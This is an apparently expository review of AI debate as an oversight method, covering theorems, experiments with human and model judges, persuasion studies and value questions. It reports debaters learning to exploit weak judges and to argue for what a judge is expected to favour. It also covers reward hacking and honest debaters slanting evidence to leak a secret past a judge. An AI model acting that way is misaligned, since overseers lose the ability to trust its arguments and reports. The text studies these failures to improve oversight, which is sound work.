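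Developers have to choose ε, the amount of rater error the system should guard against, even though many of the questions have no known correct answers to check the raters against. In some cases, experts with plenty of time could answer a sample of the questions, and developers could count how often ordinary raters disagreed with them. This would miss any errors that the raters and experts shared. Developers could also raise ε until the system stops making progress on useful tasks, then lower it slightly. This would show how much error the system can guard against while remaining useful, but the raters may make more errors than that.

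### Learning an unknown judge

Theorem 1 shows that the debater with the right answer has a winning strategy, but gives no method for finding that strategy. In practice the debaters have to learn what convinces their judge. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) study this as a learning problem in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*. They suspect that an AI system's advantage over people will come less from computing power than from what it has learned about the world.

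In each round of their model, two debaters receive a question. The Proposer chooses an answer and argues for it, the Responder argues against it, and both learn the judge's verdict. They know the set of possible judges but not which one they are facing. The correct answer is the one that a Proposer who knew the judge could defend against any reply. Nobody tells the debaters whether their answer was correct, so they can learn only from the verdicts.

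A debater trained only to win may learn very little. In one example, the debaters face the same yes-or-no question in every round, and the Proposer has two arguments. The first makes the judge give the right answer whatever the Responder says. The second lets the Responder decide the verdict. If the Responder always objects, the Proposer finds the right answer and the first argument after 1.5 failures on average. If the Responder always gives in, the Proposer has a one in four chance of starting with the wrong answer and the second argument, and it then wins every round without ever correcting its answer.

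A Responder trained to win might still give in, because the researchers score each debater by its worst case. In the worst case, the Proposer already knows the decisive argument and the Responder loses every round whatever it does, so giving in scores no worse than objecting. Lechner and colleagues propose counting only the losses that a better reply could have avoided, a measure called regret. The number of wrong answers is at most the two debaters' total regret.

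Even with this measure, competing debaters can do worse than cooperating ones. In another example, the judge always answers one special question correctly, whatever the debaters argue. The correct answer to every other question is "no", but against a determined Responder, the Proposer can get the judge to say "no" only by choosing the right one of two arguments, and the right one varies unpredictably. The Proposer can therefore answer every question correctly and still lose half its debates.

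This sets the worst-case standard at wrong answers in half the rounds. A Proposer that guesses at random whenever the special question comes up also meets it, and will be wrong half the time if that question comes up in every round. Cooperating debaters would learn the answer from the first verdict and make at most one mistake. Lechner and colleagues conclude that training debaters to cooperate may be promising.

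The theorem shows that the standard is too loose to exclude a bad Proposer. This is weaker than showing that competition prevents learning, because a competing Proposer in the example could also take its answer to the special question from the first verdict, and its worst case would be no worse. Cooperating debaters in this model also aim to make as few mistakes as possible, which the training process can't observe. Irving and colleagues made the game competitive because the training process can't observe honesty either.

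Lechner and colleagues' results about mistaken verdicts apply even when the debaters cooperate. Let d be the smallest number of mistakes that the debaters can guarantee not to exceed if the judge always follows its own rule, and let k be the number of rounds in which its verdict departs from that rule. They prove that for every d there are problems in which the debaters must make a number of mistakes proportional to kd. They also give a strategy that makes at most 16kd mistakes on average.

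For d = 10, the example has a single question, repeated in every round, and 40 possible arguments. If the answer is "no", the judge always says "no". If it is "yes", the judge says "yes" only when one of the debaters uses one particular argument, and the debaters don't know which. They can try two new arguments per round and so cover all 40 in 20 rounds. If they alternate between answering "yes" and "no", they make exactly ten mistakes and then know the truth.

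Suppose the judge fails to respond to the winning argument the first five times the debaters make it. The debaters can't rule out any argument until they have tried it six times, so covering all 40 takes 120 rounds. If the answer is "no" and they alternate as before, they make 60 mistakes instead of ten. A better strategy can lower that figure, but the total still grows in proportion to k times d. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the correct answer after each guess, k wrong labels add roughly k mistakes, plus terms that grow more slowly.

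These are worst cases, with the errors placed where they do the most damage. Errors in random rounds can also do harm if they always favour the same answer. In a third example, the correct answer is the same for every question, and for each question one of the four possible pairs of arguments leads the judge to the wrong verdict. Debaters who argue at random and follow the majority of past verdicts make fewer than nine mistakes on average, however long they continue. If the judge also gives the wrong verdict in a random third of the rounds, whatever the arguments, the chance of a correct verdict falls to 2/3 × 3/4, or one half. The verdicts then carry no information about the answer, and the debaters will be wrong half the time however long they continue.

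In this model, a verdict is wrong only if it departs from the judge's own rule. A judge who was always swayed by confident writing would therefore count as making no errors, and debaters who learned that judge's rule perfectly would give the answers that confident writing can defend.

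## Experiments with human and model judges

Experiments can show how often confident writing persuades real judges. Researchers choose questions whose answers they know and the judge doesn't, show the judge a debate, and count how often the judge picks the right answer. They then compare this with the judge's accuracy under another arrangement, usually consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer and the judge can ask it questions. In most studies, the researchers make the adviser argue for the wrong answer half the time.

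### Hidden evidence

In the first such test, a small one, Irving and colleagues used images of handwritten digits and a judge trained to identify a digit from a few of its pixels. Two debaters saw the whole image and took turns revealing pixels, one to support the true digit and the other to support a false one. The judge was right 59.4% of the time when it saw six random pixels and 88.9% of the time when the debaters chose the six pixels.

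Later experiments used text. Alicia Parrish and colleagues (2022) asked people hard reading-comprehension questions and found that debates of one or two turns didn't help them. Julian Michael and colleagues (2023) let the debaters, but not the judge, read the source text, and judges did better with a debate than with a consultant. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), consultants caused many of the judges' mistakes by obscuring the relevant evidence.

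Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) used language models as debaters and found that weaker judges became more accurate when the debaters became more persuasive. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) report in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* that the non-expert human judges in Khan's study were up to 88% accurate.

A debater in these experiments could win by quoting the passage that settled the question. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) note in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that debate helps less when the judge can also read the passage. Some of the earlier gains may therefore have come from debaters finding evidence rather than from judges evaluating it better.

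### When the judge sees everything

Zachary Kenton and colleagues (2024) had weaker models judge stronger ones on subjects including mathematics, programming and logic. When the debaters had no information that the judge lacked, debate didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

Elasky and colleagues looked for conditions under which debate does help. In their version, a strong model solves a problem and a second copy of it, the critic, says whether it agrees. A weaker model sees the problem, the solution and the arguments, and decides whether the solution is correct. The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning. For comparison, they used open consultancy, in which the adviser defends its own answer. This is a stronger baseline than ordinary consultancy because the adviser never has to argue for an answer it would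 reject.

The judge's score was macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions, so a judge that approves everything scores badly. In three of the five pairings of debater and judge, adding the critic raised the score by 14 to 16 points out of 100, although one of these gains shrank to 7 points with simpler instructions. In the other two pairings, the critic made no measurable difference.

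Most of the improvement came from judges approving fewer wrong solutions, while they rejected right ones about as often as before. This kind of improvement is more useful for training, because approving a wrong solution rewards the system for its mistake.

In the two pairings where debate didn't help, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. The judges also checked the solution much less often once a critic had spoken, and summarised its objection as if it were testimony. A further round of rebuttals made no measurable difference in any pairing, so nearly all of debate's effect came from the critic's opening statement. That fits doubly-efficient debate, in which Bob only names a step worth checking. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairings are too few to establish a rule.

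Most of these experiments use existing models as debaters, without training them on the judge's verdicts. Training is a harder test, because the debaters can learn the judge's weaknesses. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) describes two recent attempts. Wells and colleagues (2026) trained debaters with a weaker model as the judge, which raised accuracy on mathematical problems, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. Kenton and colleagues (2026) found that debate training led to less reward hacking than ordinary training on an AI model's ratings. Reward hacking is when a system earns high ratings without doing what the raters wanted.

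### Judges who already have a view

Belief bias is harder to study with obscure stories, because nobody has strong opinions about them beforehand. Rahman and colleagues used 121 claims about COVID-19, such as that homemade cloth masks block viruses less well than surgical masks. Experts had already checked the claims against scientific articles. The 68 judges were members of the public, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half sceptical. Two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o argued for and against each claim using reference sources, and the judges could question them.

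The judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% over 448 debates and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% over 448 consultancies. The gap was widest for judges with mainstream views, whose accuracy rose from 64.2% to 71.1% with a debate and fell from 63.4% to 55.9% with a consultant. Sceptical judges improved either way, and their final accuracy was 4.7 points higher with a debate, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

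The judges also stated how confident they were. Rahman and colleagues measured the accuracy of these probabilities with the Brier score, the average squared gap between stated probability and outcome, so lower is better. The score was 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies. Always saying "50%" would score 0.25, which is better than the judges did after consultancies.

Carro and colleagues tested less familiar subjects. They wrote 100 questions about ten scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic airliners, and had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, debate them. Each of the 507 participants took part in only one condition. The judges knew less than the debaters, but the researchers hid no documents from them. About half the judges started with a true general belief about the subject and half with a false one.

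Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with a debate and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% with a consultant. The debate figures are consistent with 38 of 92 people answering correctly at first and 53 at the end. That improvement is statistically significant, but 53 out of 92 is still compatible with guessing. The debate group also started ten points below the consultancy group, so it had more room to improve.

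Pooling the verdicts of several judges helped. A weighted vote was correct 45.8% of the time before the debate and 65.3% of the time after it. Discussion among the judges after the debate did not improve the results further.

Model judges gave mixed results on the same debates. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. When Carro and colleagues instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to hold a false belief about the subject, it got 13.1% of the questions right before the debate and 8.1% after.

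They also had panels of seven model judges discuss their verdicts. When all seven were copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in a correct minority gave up the right answer 16.5% of the time, while judges in a mistaken minority adopted it only 8.6% of the time. In panels that mixed different models, the figures were 11.1% and 27.8%. Copies of one model tend to share mistakes, and discussion seems to have reinforced them.

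### An adviser who is usually right

Consultancy does badly in these studies partly because the adviser is wrong half the time. Rahman and colleagues' results show how much depends on this:

| Consultant's answer | Judge's first answer | Sessions | Judge right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 135 | 89.6% |
| Right | Wrong | 83 | 74.7% |
| Wrong | Right | 140 | 49.3% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 90 | 18.9% |

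Consultants with the wrong answer persuaded half of the judges who had been right to change their answers. Judges ended up right in 84% of the sessions with a truthful consultant and 37% of the sessions with one who argued for the wrong answer. If those rates stayed the same, a consultant would have had to be right about 70% of the time for judges to match the 70.1% accuracy they achieved with a debate. People often consult AI systems that they know are right more often than that.

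Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, studied judges in this position. They first re-examined a well-known positive result from Samuel Bowman and colleagues (2022), who found that people who chatted with a language model answered difficult questions better than either the people or the model did alone. This suggested that people could oversee a model by questioning it.

When Recchia and colleagues went back to the transcripts, they found that people who answered correctly on a test of factual knowledge had sent the model 4.5 messages on average, compared with 5.6 for those who answered incorrectly. People did best when they sent none. Harder questions may lead to both longer conversations and more wrong answers, so this doesn't show that questioning the model did harm, but it gives little sign that cross-examination was what helped.

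Recchia and colleagues suggest that people answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest. Suppose someone knows the answers to 40 of 100 questions, and the model has a 70% chance of being right on each question. The person can then expect to get 40 + 42 = 82 right without checking an argument, which beats the model's 70. The benefit disappears if the model's 70 correct answers include those 40. Recchia and colleagues found no such pattern on Bowman and colleagues' other test, which was about long stories that people had no time to read in full.

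They then ran two experiments of their own. In the first, 192 people answered difficult two-choice questions with help from GPT-3.5. The model alone was right 75% of the time, compared with 69% for people who could chat with it. Others also saw the model's arguments for both answers, a one-turn debate, and were right 73% of the time, which was not significantly different from the model alone.

The main experiment gave 106 people more time, about 20 minutes per question, to research GPT-4's answers online. Each person answered 48 questions on surgery, contract law, evidence law and Lojban, an invented language. They saw GPT-4's answer to each question and knew that its answers were right most of the time but not always. Half of them also received a list of points to investigate, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. Participants were right 73% of the time with the list and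 74% without it. Accepting every GPT-4 answer would have scored 75%.

On average, the research made people more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, though less so than when it was right. Many treated a failure to find contrary evidence as support. One participant wrote about a legal question, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided". Experts who reviewed the lists for the questions GPT-4 got wrong thought only 39% of the points would have led a layperson towards the right answer.

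These experiments didn't test a full debate, in which an opponent would have looked for contrary evidence. But Recchia and colleagues knew of no published study in which any oversight method with human judges had beaten a leading model that argues for its own answer. Carro and colleagues' later study doesn't fill that gap, because they assigned the consultant its answers.

### The right verdict for the wrong reason

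Most studies score only the judge's verdict. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) point out in *FindTheFlaws* that this gives little evidence of whether a judge who rejected a flawed solution found the actual flaw. A judge who distrusts a medical argument because it is badly written gets the same credit as one who noticed the wrong dose, but will probably do worse when a flawed argument is well written.

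To allow a finer test, they published solutions to problems in medicine, mathematics, science, programming, law and Lojban. Experts marked the errors in most of them. One set consists of arguments that reach the right verdict on a computer program but misidentify what is wrong with it. A judge who accepts such an argument makes a mistake that scoring only verdicts would not detect.

### When nobody holds the answer

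All these measures need an answer key. Even the COVID-19 claims had one, because scientific evidence settled them although the public disagreed. So we can't infer from a judge's 70% accuracy on such claims how often the judge would be right about whether a tax is fair or a promise is binding. We could do so only if people judged both kinds of question equally well, which nobody could test without an answer key for the value questions. Researchers who study political and moral questions have measured other things.

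In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) measured how far people changed their minds. Participants rated their agreement with a UK policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a person who argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. The human persuaders included 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics and prepared for weeks.

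Compared with a neutral chat, the AI systems changed people's opinions by about 14 points and the debaters changed them by 8. Coaching from the AI system that had beaten them narrowed the gap but didn't close it. In a separate test with real money, people who had talked to an AI system gave an average of about 15 pence more of a £1 bonus to charity than people who had talked to professional fundraisers. The changes of opinion mostly faded. Among people surveyed again five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

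These figures don't show whether people moved towards a better view. The researchers did check the persuaders' factual claims, and the results give little reason to hope that listeners will notice falsehoods. The AI systems made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers restricted them to messages of human length at human speed, they made about 12 and did no better than the coached debaters. Across the groups of persuaders, the number of claims predicted the change of opinion better than the number of accurate claims did. The share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost unrelated to whether the listener felt lied to (a correlation of 0.05).

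These conversations had no opponent, so they resemble consultancy more than debate. A second debater might have exposed the false claims. Debate experiments also usually limit how much each side may write (Carro and colleagues allowed 100 words a turn), which removes much of what made the AI systems persuasive. But a judge who can't recognise a false claim depends entirely on the opponent to point it out, and must then decide which debater to believe.

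### Debates on moral questions

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, held debates on questions with no answer key. They collected 300 moral dilemmas and contentious questions, such as whether to do one's duty or see a wrongdoer punished. They asked each of four models for its view several times and in different words, kept the 145 questions on which every model gave a stable answer, and treated that answer as the model's belief. The models then debated one another, with a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, as judge instead of a human.

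In part of the experiment, each model read a description of the judge and then chose which side to defend. The researchers had invented these descriptions so that the judge's views would clash with the model's own, while the actual judge had instructions to be objective. The models often switched to the side the described judge would favour, but they rarely switched when they had no description. The result suggests that debaters will argue for what they expect the judge to like.

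All four models won more often when they defended their own view than when they argued against it. Carro and colleagues take this as evidence that lying is harder than refuting a lie. A simpler explanation may be that models trained on similar text lean the same way on moral questions, so a debater defending its own view may also be defending the judge's. The researchers dropped the questions on which any model wavered, which probably made such agreement more likely. When GPT-5 compared single arguments without seeing who had made them, it generally rated arguments against the debater's own view as clearer and more relevant.

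Researchers can detect some errors without knowing the right answers. When the debaters took turns, so that the second could reply to the first in each round, the judge favoured the second speaker in nearly every pairing of models. Speaking order does not affect whether a promise is binding, so if the questions have right answers, some of those verdicts must have been wrong.

Carro and colleagues also measured how consistently the judge ruled on the same question with different debaters. In debates where both sides spoke at once, its verdicts agreed 84.5% of the time. They suggest that the judge's prior beliefs played a large part in this consistency. If 84.5% is the share of verdicts that matched the judge's usual verdict on each question, and each question has a right answer, then the judge's accuracy could have been anywhere from 15.5% (if its usual verdict was always wrong) to 84.5% (if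 it was always right).

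## When a convincing explanation shows that its conclusion is true

A judge can reach the same verdict on an argument by checking a proof, weighing good evidence, understanding an explanation or simply giving in to persuasion.

A proof is something nobody can produce for a false claim. The number 83 proves that 8,051 has a factor smaller than 90, because 83 divides 8,051 and no number below 90 would if the claim were false. In an interactive proof, the verifier can still accept a false claim, but soundness guarantees that the probability of this is small. Evidence is weaker than proof. An observation is evidence for a claim if it is more likely when the claim is true than when it is false, and the ratio of the two probabilities measures its strength. If a judge accepts 90% of true claims and 30% of false ones, the ratio is 3, so a claim with a 50% chance of being true has a 75% chance once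 the judge accepts it.

Explanation and persuasion are both defined by their effect on the listener. An explanation produces understanding, so that someone who has followed it can say why the claim holds. Persuasion produces belief by any means. A good classroom proof that the angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees establishes the claim, explains it and persuades students of it, which may be why people rarely separate these.

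### Convinced but none the wiser

Mathematicians who show someone a proof risk having it stolen. Blum (1986), in *How to Prove a Theorem So No One Else Can Claim It*, describes how to avoid this with a zero-knowledge proof. It gives highly convincing, though not certain, evidence that a theorem is true and that the prover knows a proof, without giving any information about the proof itself.

In the standard example, Peggy knows how to colour the points of a graph with three colours so that every link joins points of different colours, and she wants to convince Vic that this is possible. The names are those used by Stinson (1995) in *Cryptography*. Peggy shuffles the colours at random, so that all the red points might become blue, and locks each point's colour in its own box. Vic picks a link at random. Peggy opens the boxes at its two ends, and Vic checks that the colours differ. They repeat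 this with newly shuffled colours and new boxes. On a computer, a commitment scheme replaces the boxes, letting Peggy fix a value that Vic can't read and that she can later reveal but not change.

If the graph has no such colouring, at least one link must be faulty whatever Peggy puts in the boxes. With 1,000 links, Vic has at least a 1 in 1,000 chance of picking a faulty one in each round. After 20,000 rounds, the chance that a false claim survives is at most about one in 500 million.

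In each round, though, Vic sees only two different colours in a random order, which he could have made up himself. Peggy reshuffles the colours every time, so he can't combine what he sees in different rounds. At the end he is almost certain that a colouring exists, but he doesn't know whether a given pair of unlinked points has the same colour.

The method is general, because any claim in NP can be turned into a claim about colouring a graph. Goldreich (2003) notes that any commitment scheme is enough to turn any NP proof system into a zero-knowledge one. "This theorem has a formal proof of at most 17 million lines" is a claim in NP. In principle, then, Alpöge could have convinced other mathematicians that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis without showing them any of the proof, though this would have taken an enormous amount of computation. They would have had excellent grounds for believing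 the hypothesis without learning why it was true.

### Understanding something false

People are poor judges of how well they understand things. Rozenblit and Keil called one form of this the illusion of explanatory depth. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their method. Participants rated how well they understood 48 items, such as zippers and can openers. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of how four of them worked, answered a test question, read an expert's explanation and rated themselves again. Their ratings fell once they tried to explain. People overestimated their grasp of causal mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, such as national capitals, or procedures, such as cooking pasta.

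Explaining an argument back would reveal a gap in the judge's understanding, but not a fault in the argument. In *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding*, Kulgemeyer and Wittwer (2022) randomly assigned 149 trainee primary teachers to watch one of two videos about force, each a little over two minutes long. One was correct, and the other taught that a moving object stores force and stops when that force runs out. The videos had the same design and speaker and were about equally easy to follow.

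| | False video | Correct video |
|---|---|---|
| Belief of having understood (1 = strongest, 5 = weakest) | 1.66 | 1.71 |
| Score for the misconception, before and after (0 to 1) | 0.34, 0.65 | 0.33, 0.35 |
| Score for correct physics, before and after (0 to 1) | 0.48, 0.50 | 0.45, 0.63 |

The two groups were about equally sure that they had understood, so their feeling of understanding was no evidence that the explanation was true. Those who saw the false video had learned a wrong theory, which they could now apply to new questions. The researchers had chosen a mistake that everyday experience seems to support, and viewers may have trusted a video because it was part of a study, so other false explanations may be less convincing.

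Scientists may be subject to the same illusion. In *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*, Heck (2026) argues that scientific explanations are always incomplete and that researchers should treat them as provisional. He recommends tools such as preregistration, in which researchers publish their hypotheses and planned analyses before collecting data. This makes it harder to adjust an explanation to fit the results.

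### Four conditions

Acceptance by a judge shows that a conclusion is true if four conditions hold:

1. The question has an answer that does not depend on this judge's verdict.
2. The leaf judgments, the small questions that the judge answers directly, are reliable and do not shift with the way someone presents them.
3. The rule that combines the leaf judgments into a conclusion is fixed and correct.
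4. An opponent can refute any false claim at a feasible cost, and has a reason to do so.

If these conditions all hold, any false conclusion rests on at least one false smaller claim, which Bob can find and the judge will recognise as false. The judge will therefore accept only true conclusions.

If the question has no answer independent of the judge, "false" only means "rejected by this judge". If leaf judgments are unreliable, Alice can steer the debate towards a number that the judge mistakes for a prime. If the combining rule is wrong, the judge might count 66 papers based on the same faulty data as 66 separate pieces of evidence. If refuting a claim takes too much work, Alice can hide her error in an obfuscated argument. In practice these conditions usually hold only partly. Acceptance is then evidence for a claim, and its strength depends on how often the judge accepts false claims.

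None of the conditions requires the judge to understand why the conclusion is true. A proof in Lean comes close to meeting them all. Whether a theorem follows from the axioms doesn't depend on who reads the proof. Each leaf judgment is whether one step follows by a listed rule, and the program gives the same answer regardless of the author's style. The combining rule is that every step must be valid, and finding an invalid step takes no longer than checking them all. A proof written for human readers meets the conditions less well, because authors leave out steps and a confident "clearly" can lead a reader to overlook a gap.

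A game of Go judged by a novice meets the four conditions for some questions but not others. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, treat a match as a debate in which each move is an argument for "my strategy is the better one". If the question is who won, all four conditions hold, because the novice can count the score and either player will object to a mistake. If the question is whether Black's opening move was good, the novice's leaf judgments are still reliable, but the rule "whoever won opened well" is wrong unless both players play perfectly afterwards. The reply that would exploit a bad opening may be too hard for either player to find. Kovařík and Carey add that stronger players can win from worse positions, and that a losing player may complicate the game on purpose. The match can therefore settle who won but provides only modest evidence about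 the opening move.

Suppose a doctor looks at a mole and says, without explanation, that it is harmless. Whether that is true doesn't depend on whether the patient believes it. The patient makes no judgment about the mole and couldn't refute the doctor, but can judge the doctor's record. Say the doctor calls 95% of harmless moles harmless, but also 10% of dangerous ones, and that 1 in 20 of the moles patients bring in is dangerous. Then a mole the doctor calls harmless has about a 1 in 180 chance of being dangerous.

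A doctor's record of correctly identifying dangerous moles is strong evidence even without an explanation. Recchia and colleagues' participants, too, gained nothing by researching GPT-4's answers instead of simply accepting them. But the doctor's record exists only because someone later found out which moles were dangerous, for example by a biopsy. If the doctor did explain, the patient might learn something, but *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* warns that people who believe in a source's authority may mistake a shallow explanation for a deep one.

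### When the honest side runs out of turns

Kovařík and Carey's model makes the judge almost ideal in order to isolate the effect of how much evidence a refutation needs. The answer to a question depends on some features of the world. Two debaters who know all the features take turns revealing them, N each, and cannot lie because the judge can check. The judge updates correctly on each feature and ends with an estimate. Each debater is rewarded for having given an answer closer to that estimate than the opponent's.

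When each debater may reveal N features, debate favours the truth if the answer depends on at most N of them, because an honest debater can reveal them all without help. If the answer depends on N + 1, the result can be as wrong as possible. Suppose a lottery ticket wins only if all eleven of its digits match the draw, each debater may reveal ten facts, and the ticket has won. Alice reveals ten matching digits, and Bob reveals only irrelevant facts. The judge knows that the last digit had a 1 in 10 chance of matching, and so puts the chance of a win at 10%. Both debaters expect this, so their best answer is "10%", although the correct answer is 100%. The error would be larger if a match were less likely.

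Kovařík and Carey call such questions unfair, because one side needs more arguments than the other. They describe two further difficulties:

- **Unstable debates.** Suppose the question is whether an odd number of committee members voted yes. If each vote was as likely to be yes as no, the judge learns nothing until the last vote comes out. If yes votes were rare, the judge is confident throughout but changes sides with every yes vote that a debater reveals.
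- **Distracting evidence.** Bob says that a bridge contains steel from a recalled batch, and Alice has to use a turn to show that engineers replaced it. If each objection takes several turns to answer, Bob can stall until the judge's patience runs out.

Even when each argument is an independent piece of evidence, a short debate can mislead the judge. Suppose Alice has three arguments that each double the odds in her favour, while Bob has ten that each multiply the odds against her by 1.5. A judge who starts from even odds and hears all thirteen should give Alice's claim a 12% chance. If each side has only three turns, the judge hears all of Alice's arguments but only three of Bob's, and gives her claim a 70% chance. Kovařík and Carey get better guarantees when the importance of the features falls off quickly. If each feature is half as important as the one before, 25 rounds are enough to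 bring the error below about 3% of the largest possible difference, even if each argument reveals only one binary digit of a feature.

They also suggest that if swapping the order of the speakers changes the payoffs much, the debate is probably far from tracking the truth. By this test, the preference for the second speaker in Carro and colleagues' moral debates is a bad sign. Passing the test is weaker evidence that a debate does track the truth, since the lottery ticket debate comes out at 10% whoever speaks first.

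These results are more pessimistic than they need to be because the model's judge ignores the fact that debaters choose what to reveal. A shrewder judge would notice that Bob knew the whole ticket but never pointed to a digit that failed to match, and would conclude that there wasn't one. The theorems about optimal debate also rely on inferring that a claim is true when an able opponent doesn't challenge it.

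### Honest but slanted

The inference from convincing to true covers only the claims that the opponent has a reason to challenge. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) describes a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. Alice correctly argues that it is, but she also wants the judge to think that neglected maintenance caused the damage. She can choose evidence that proves the bridge is unsafe and also suggests neglect. Bob gains only by showing that the bridge is safe, so he has no reason to challenge that suggestion.

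Their simplest example is a search. Suppose an inspector must name one cracked bolt on a bridge that has many on both its north and south sides. Any cracked bolt is a correct answer, so the inspector can pass on information about a secret by favouring one side or the other, without ever giving a wrong answer.

Holland and colleagues prove a related result about the debate protocol that Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed for judgments that vary randomly. In this protocol, Alice states a probability for each bit of a computation, and she can shift every probability slightly up or down, depending on the secret. If each shift is small enough, an honest Bob will rarely catch it, and Alice's chance of winning stays within about 1.4 percentage points of the probability that the computation accepts. The information that the transcript leaks grows at least in proportion to the number of steps, until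 it reveals the secret. In the most favourable case for the protocol's accuracy (K = 1), the shift must stay below 1 in 2,400, so the leak probably becomes serious only after millions of steps.

The theorem allows figures that are slightly off, whereas every answer in the search is exactly right. The theorem also measures how much an observer could work out from the transcript. It doesn't show that a human judge would be misled or would even notice.

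As a partial remedy, Holland and colleagues let Bob object when Alice's figures have drifted in one direction over a stretch of recent rounds. The judge then checks the whole stretch. Their guarantee becomes stricter than the original limit only when the stretch is longer than 256 rounds, and longer stretches need more human judgments. The check also measures only the average drift, so Alice could keep the average near zero by shifting her figures alternately up and down, reversing the pattern according to the secret.

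### Checking an answer without seeing the reasons

Sometimes people want a judge to learn only whether an answer is correct. An employer needs to know whether an employee is fit to work at heights, but has no right to the medical records. A drug company wants to prove that a molecule has certain properties without revealing its structure. Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026) ask in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* whether zero-knowledge proofs can make this possible when the answer depends on an oracle, such as a physician's judgment or a laboratory test.

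They prove that in general this is impossible, even if the verifier may do far more work than the original computation. Suppose a company claims to have a molecule that passes 100 tests. A cheat without one could pick a structure at random and behave exactly as an honest company would if that molecule had passed. A buyer who never tests that molecule gets the same messages and test results whether the company is honest or cheating, so must reach the same verdict. To catch the cheat, the buyer has to order a test of that molecule, which means knowing its structure. Vic avoided this problem because he could compare two colours himself without asking an oracle. The proof assumes that test results follow no pattern, so it leaves open whether zero-knowledge checks are possible for particular tests whose results do follow one.

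A second debater doesn't help. If Bob knows the secret, he can tell the judge. If he doesn't, he and the judge are in the same position as the buyer, and one of them has to learn the structure.

The laboratory can avoid the problem by attaching a digital signature to each result. The company can then prove, in zero knowledge, that it holds signed results showing that one molecule passed every test. Checking a signature is an ordinary calculation, so this claim is in NP, and existing methods apply under a standard cryptographic assumption. The verifier also does little work. Chiesa and colleagues therefore present signatures as an alternative to debate that relies on an honest signer instead of an honest opponent.

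The signer sees every question, and everyone has to trust it to sign only genuine answers. A physician's signature shows that the physician judged the employee fit to work at heights. If that judgment was wrong, the proof will still be accepted.

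## What would make an answer to a value question correct

A hospital has one intensive-care bed left and two patients who will almost certainly die without it. One is 30 and has a 50% chance of surviving with the bed. The other is 70 and has a 60% chance. Should the bed go to the younger patient?

Hospital records could help settle a disagreement between two debaters about the survival figures. But the debaters might agree on every medical fact and still disagree about who should get the bed. In a sound debate, false claims lose, so nobody can say whether a debate about the bed is sound without first saying what would make "yes" a false answer.

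### Choosing the set

The theorems represent a yes-or-no question as the set L of inputs whose answer is "yes". An input could be a description of two patients, and L would contain every description for which the younger one should get the bed. If each description recorded only four yes-or-no facts, such as whether the younger patient has the better chance, there would be 16 possible descriptions and 2¹⁶ = 65,536 ways to sort them into "yes" and "no". One of these sets contains every description and another contains none, and Theorem 1 provides a suitable judge for both. It is up to moral philosophy to determine which set is right.

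If a younger and an older patient have equally good claims to a bed, either choice may be acceptable. The answer to "Should the bed go to the younger patient?" would then be "no", and so would the answer to the same question about the older patient. A "no" to the first question therefore doesn't mean that the older patient should get the bed.

Philosophers have given several accounts of what makes a moral answer correct. Each implies a different problem and a different meaning of soundness:

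| A correct answer is one that | L contains the cases where | The judge is | A sound debate is one where | What could show the judge wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fits the moral facts, whatever anyone thinks | the moral fact is "yes" | a fallible detector of moral facts | claims contrary to the facts lose | the facts, which nobody can inspect separately |
| an informed and reflective person would endorse | an idealised judge would say "yes" | an ordinary person standing in for the idealised judge | claims that the idealised judge would reject lose | the idealised judge, whom nobody can consult |
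| a fair procedure yields | the procedure gave "yes" | part of the procedure | the participants followed the rules | only a breach of the rules |
| belongs to the most coherent set of judgments and principles | that set includes "yes" | whoever compares two sets for coherence | a less coherent set loses to a better one | a more coherent set |

### Facts that don't depend on the judge

Moral realists believe that if the younger patient should get the bed, this would be true even if everyone thought otherwise. Their account makes value questions most like factoring. The answer doesn't depend on the judge's verdict, so the first of the four conditions for trusting a judge is met, and soundness has its usual meaning.

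But nobody can measure it. If most of the judges who hear the debate about the intensive-care bed say "yes", that is evidence for "yes", unless questions about age systematically mislead people, in which case it is evidence against "yes". With prime numbers, researchers could check for such errors by asking the judges about numbers they had already tested, but they have no known answers to use for intensive-care beds.

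Even if moral facts exist, a debate might not be able to establish them. Theorem 1 covers only problems in PSPACE, and for most sets of inputs, no program can decide whether a given input belongs to the set, because there are far more sets than programs.

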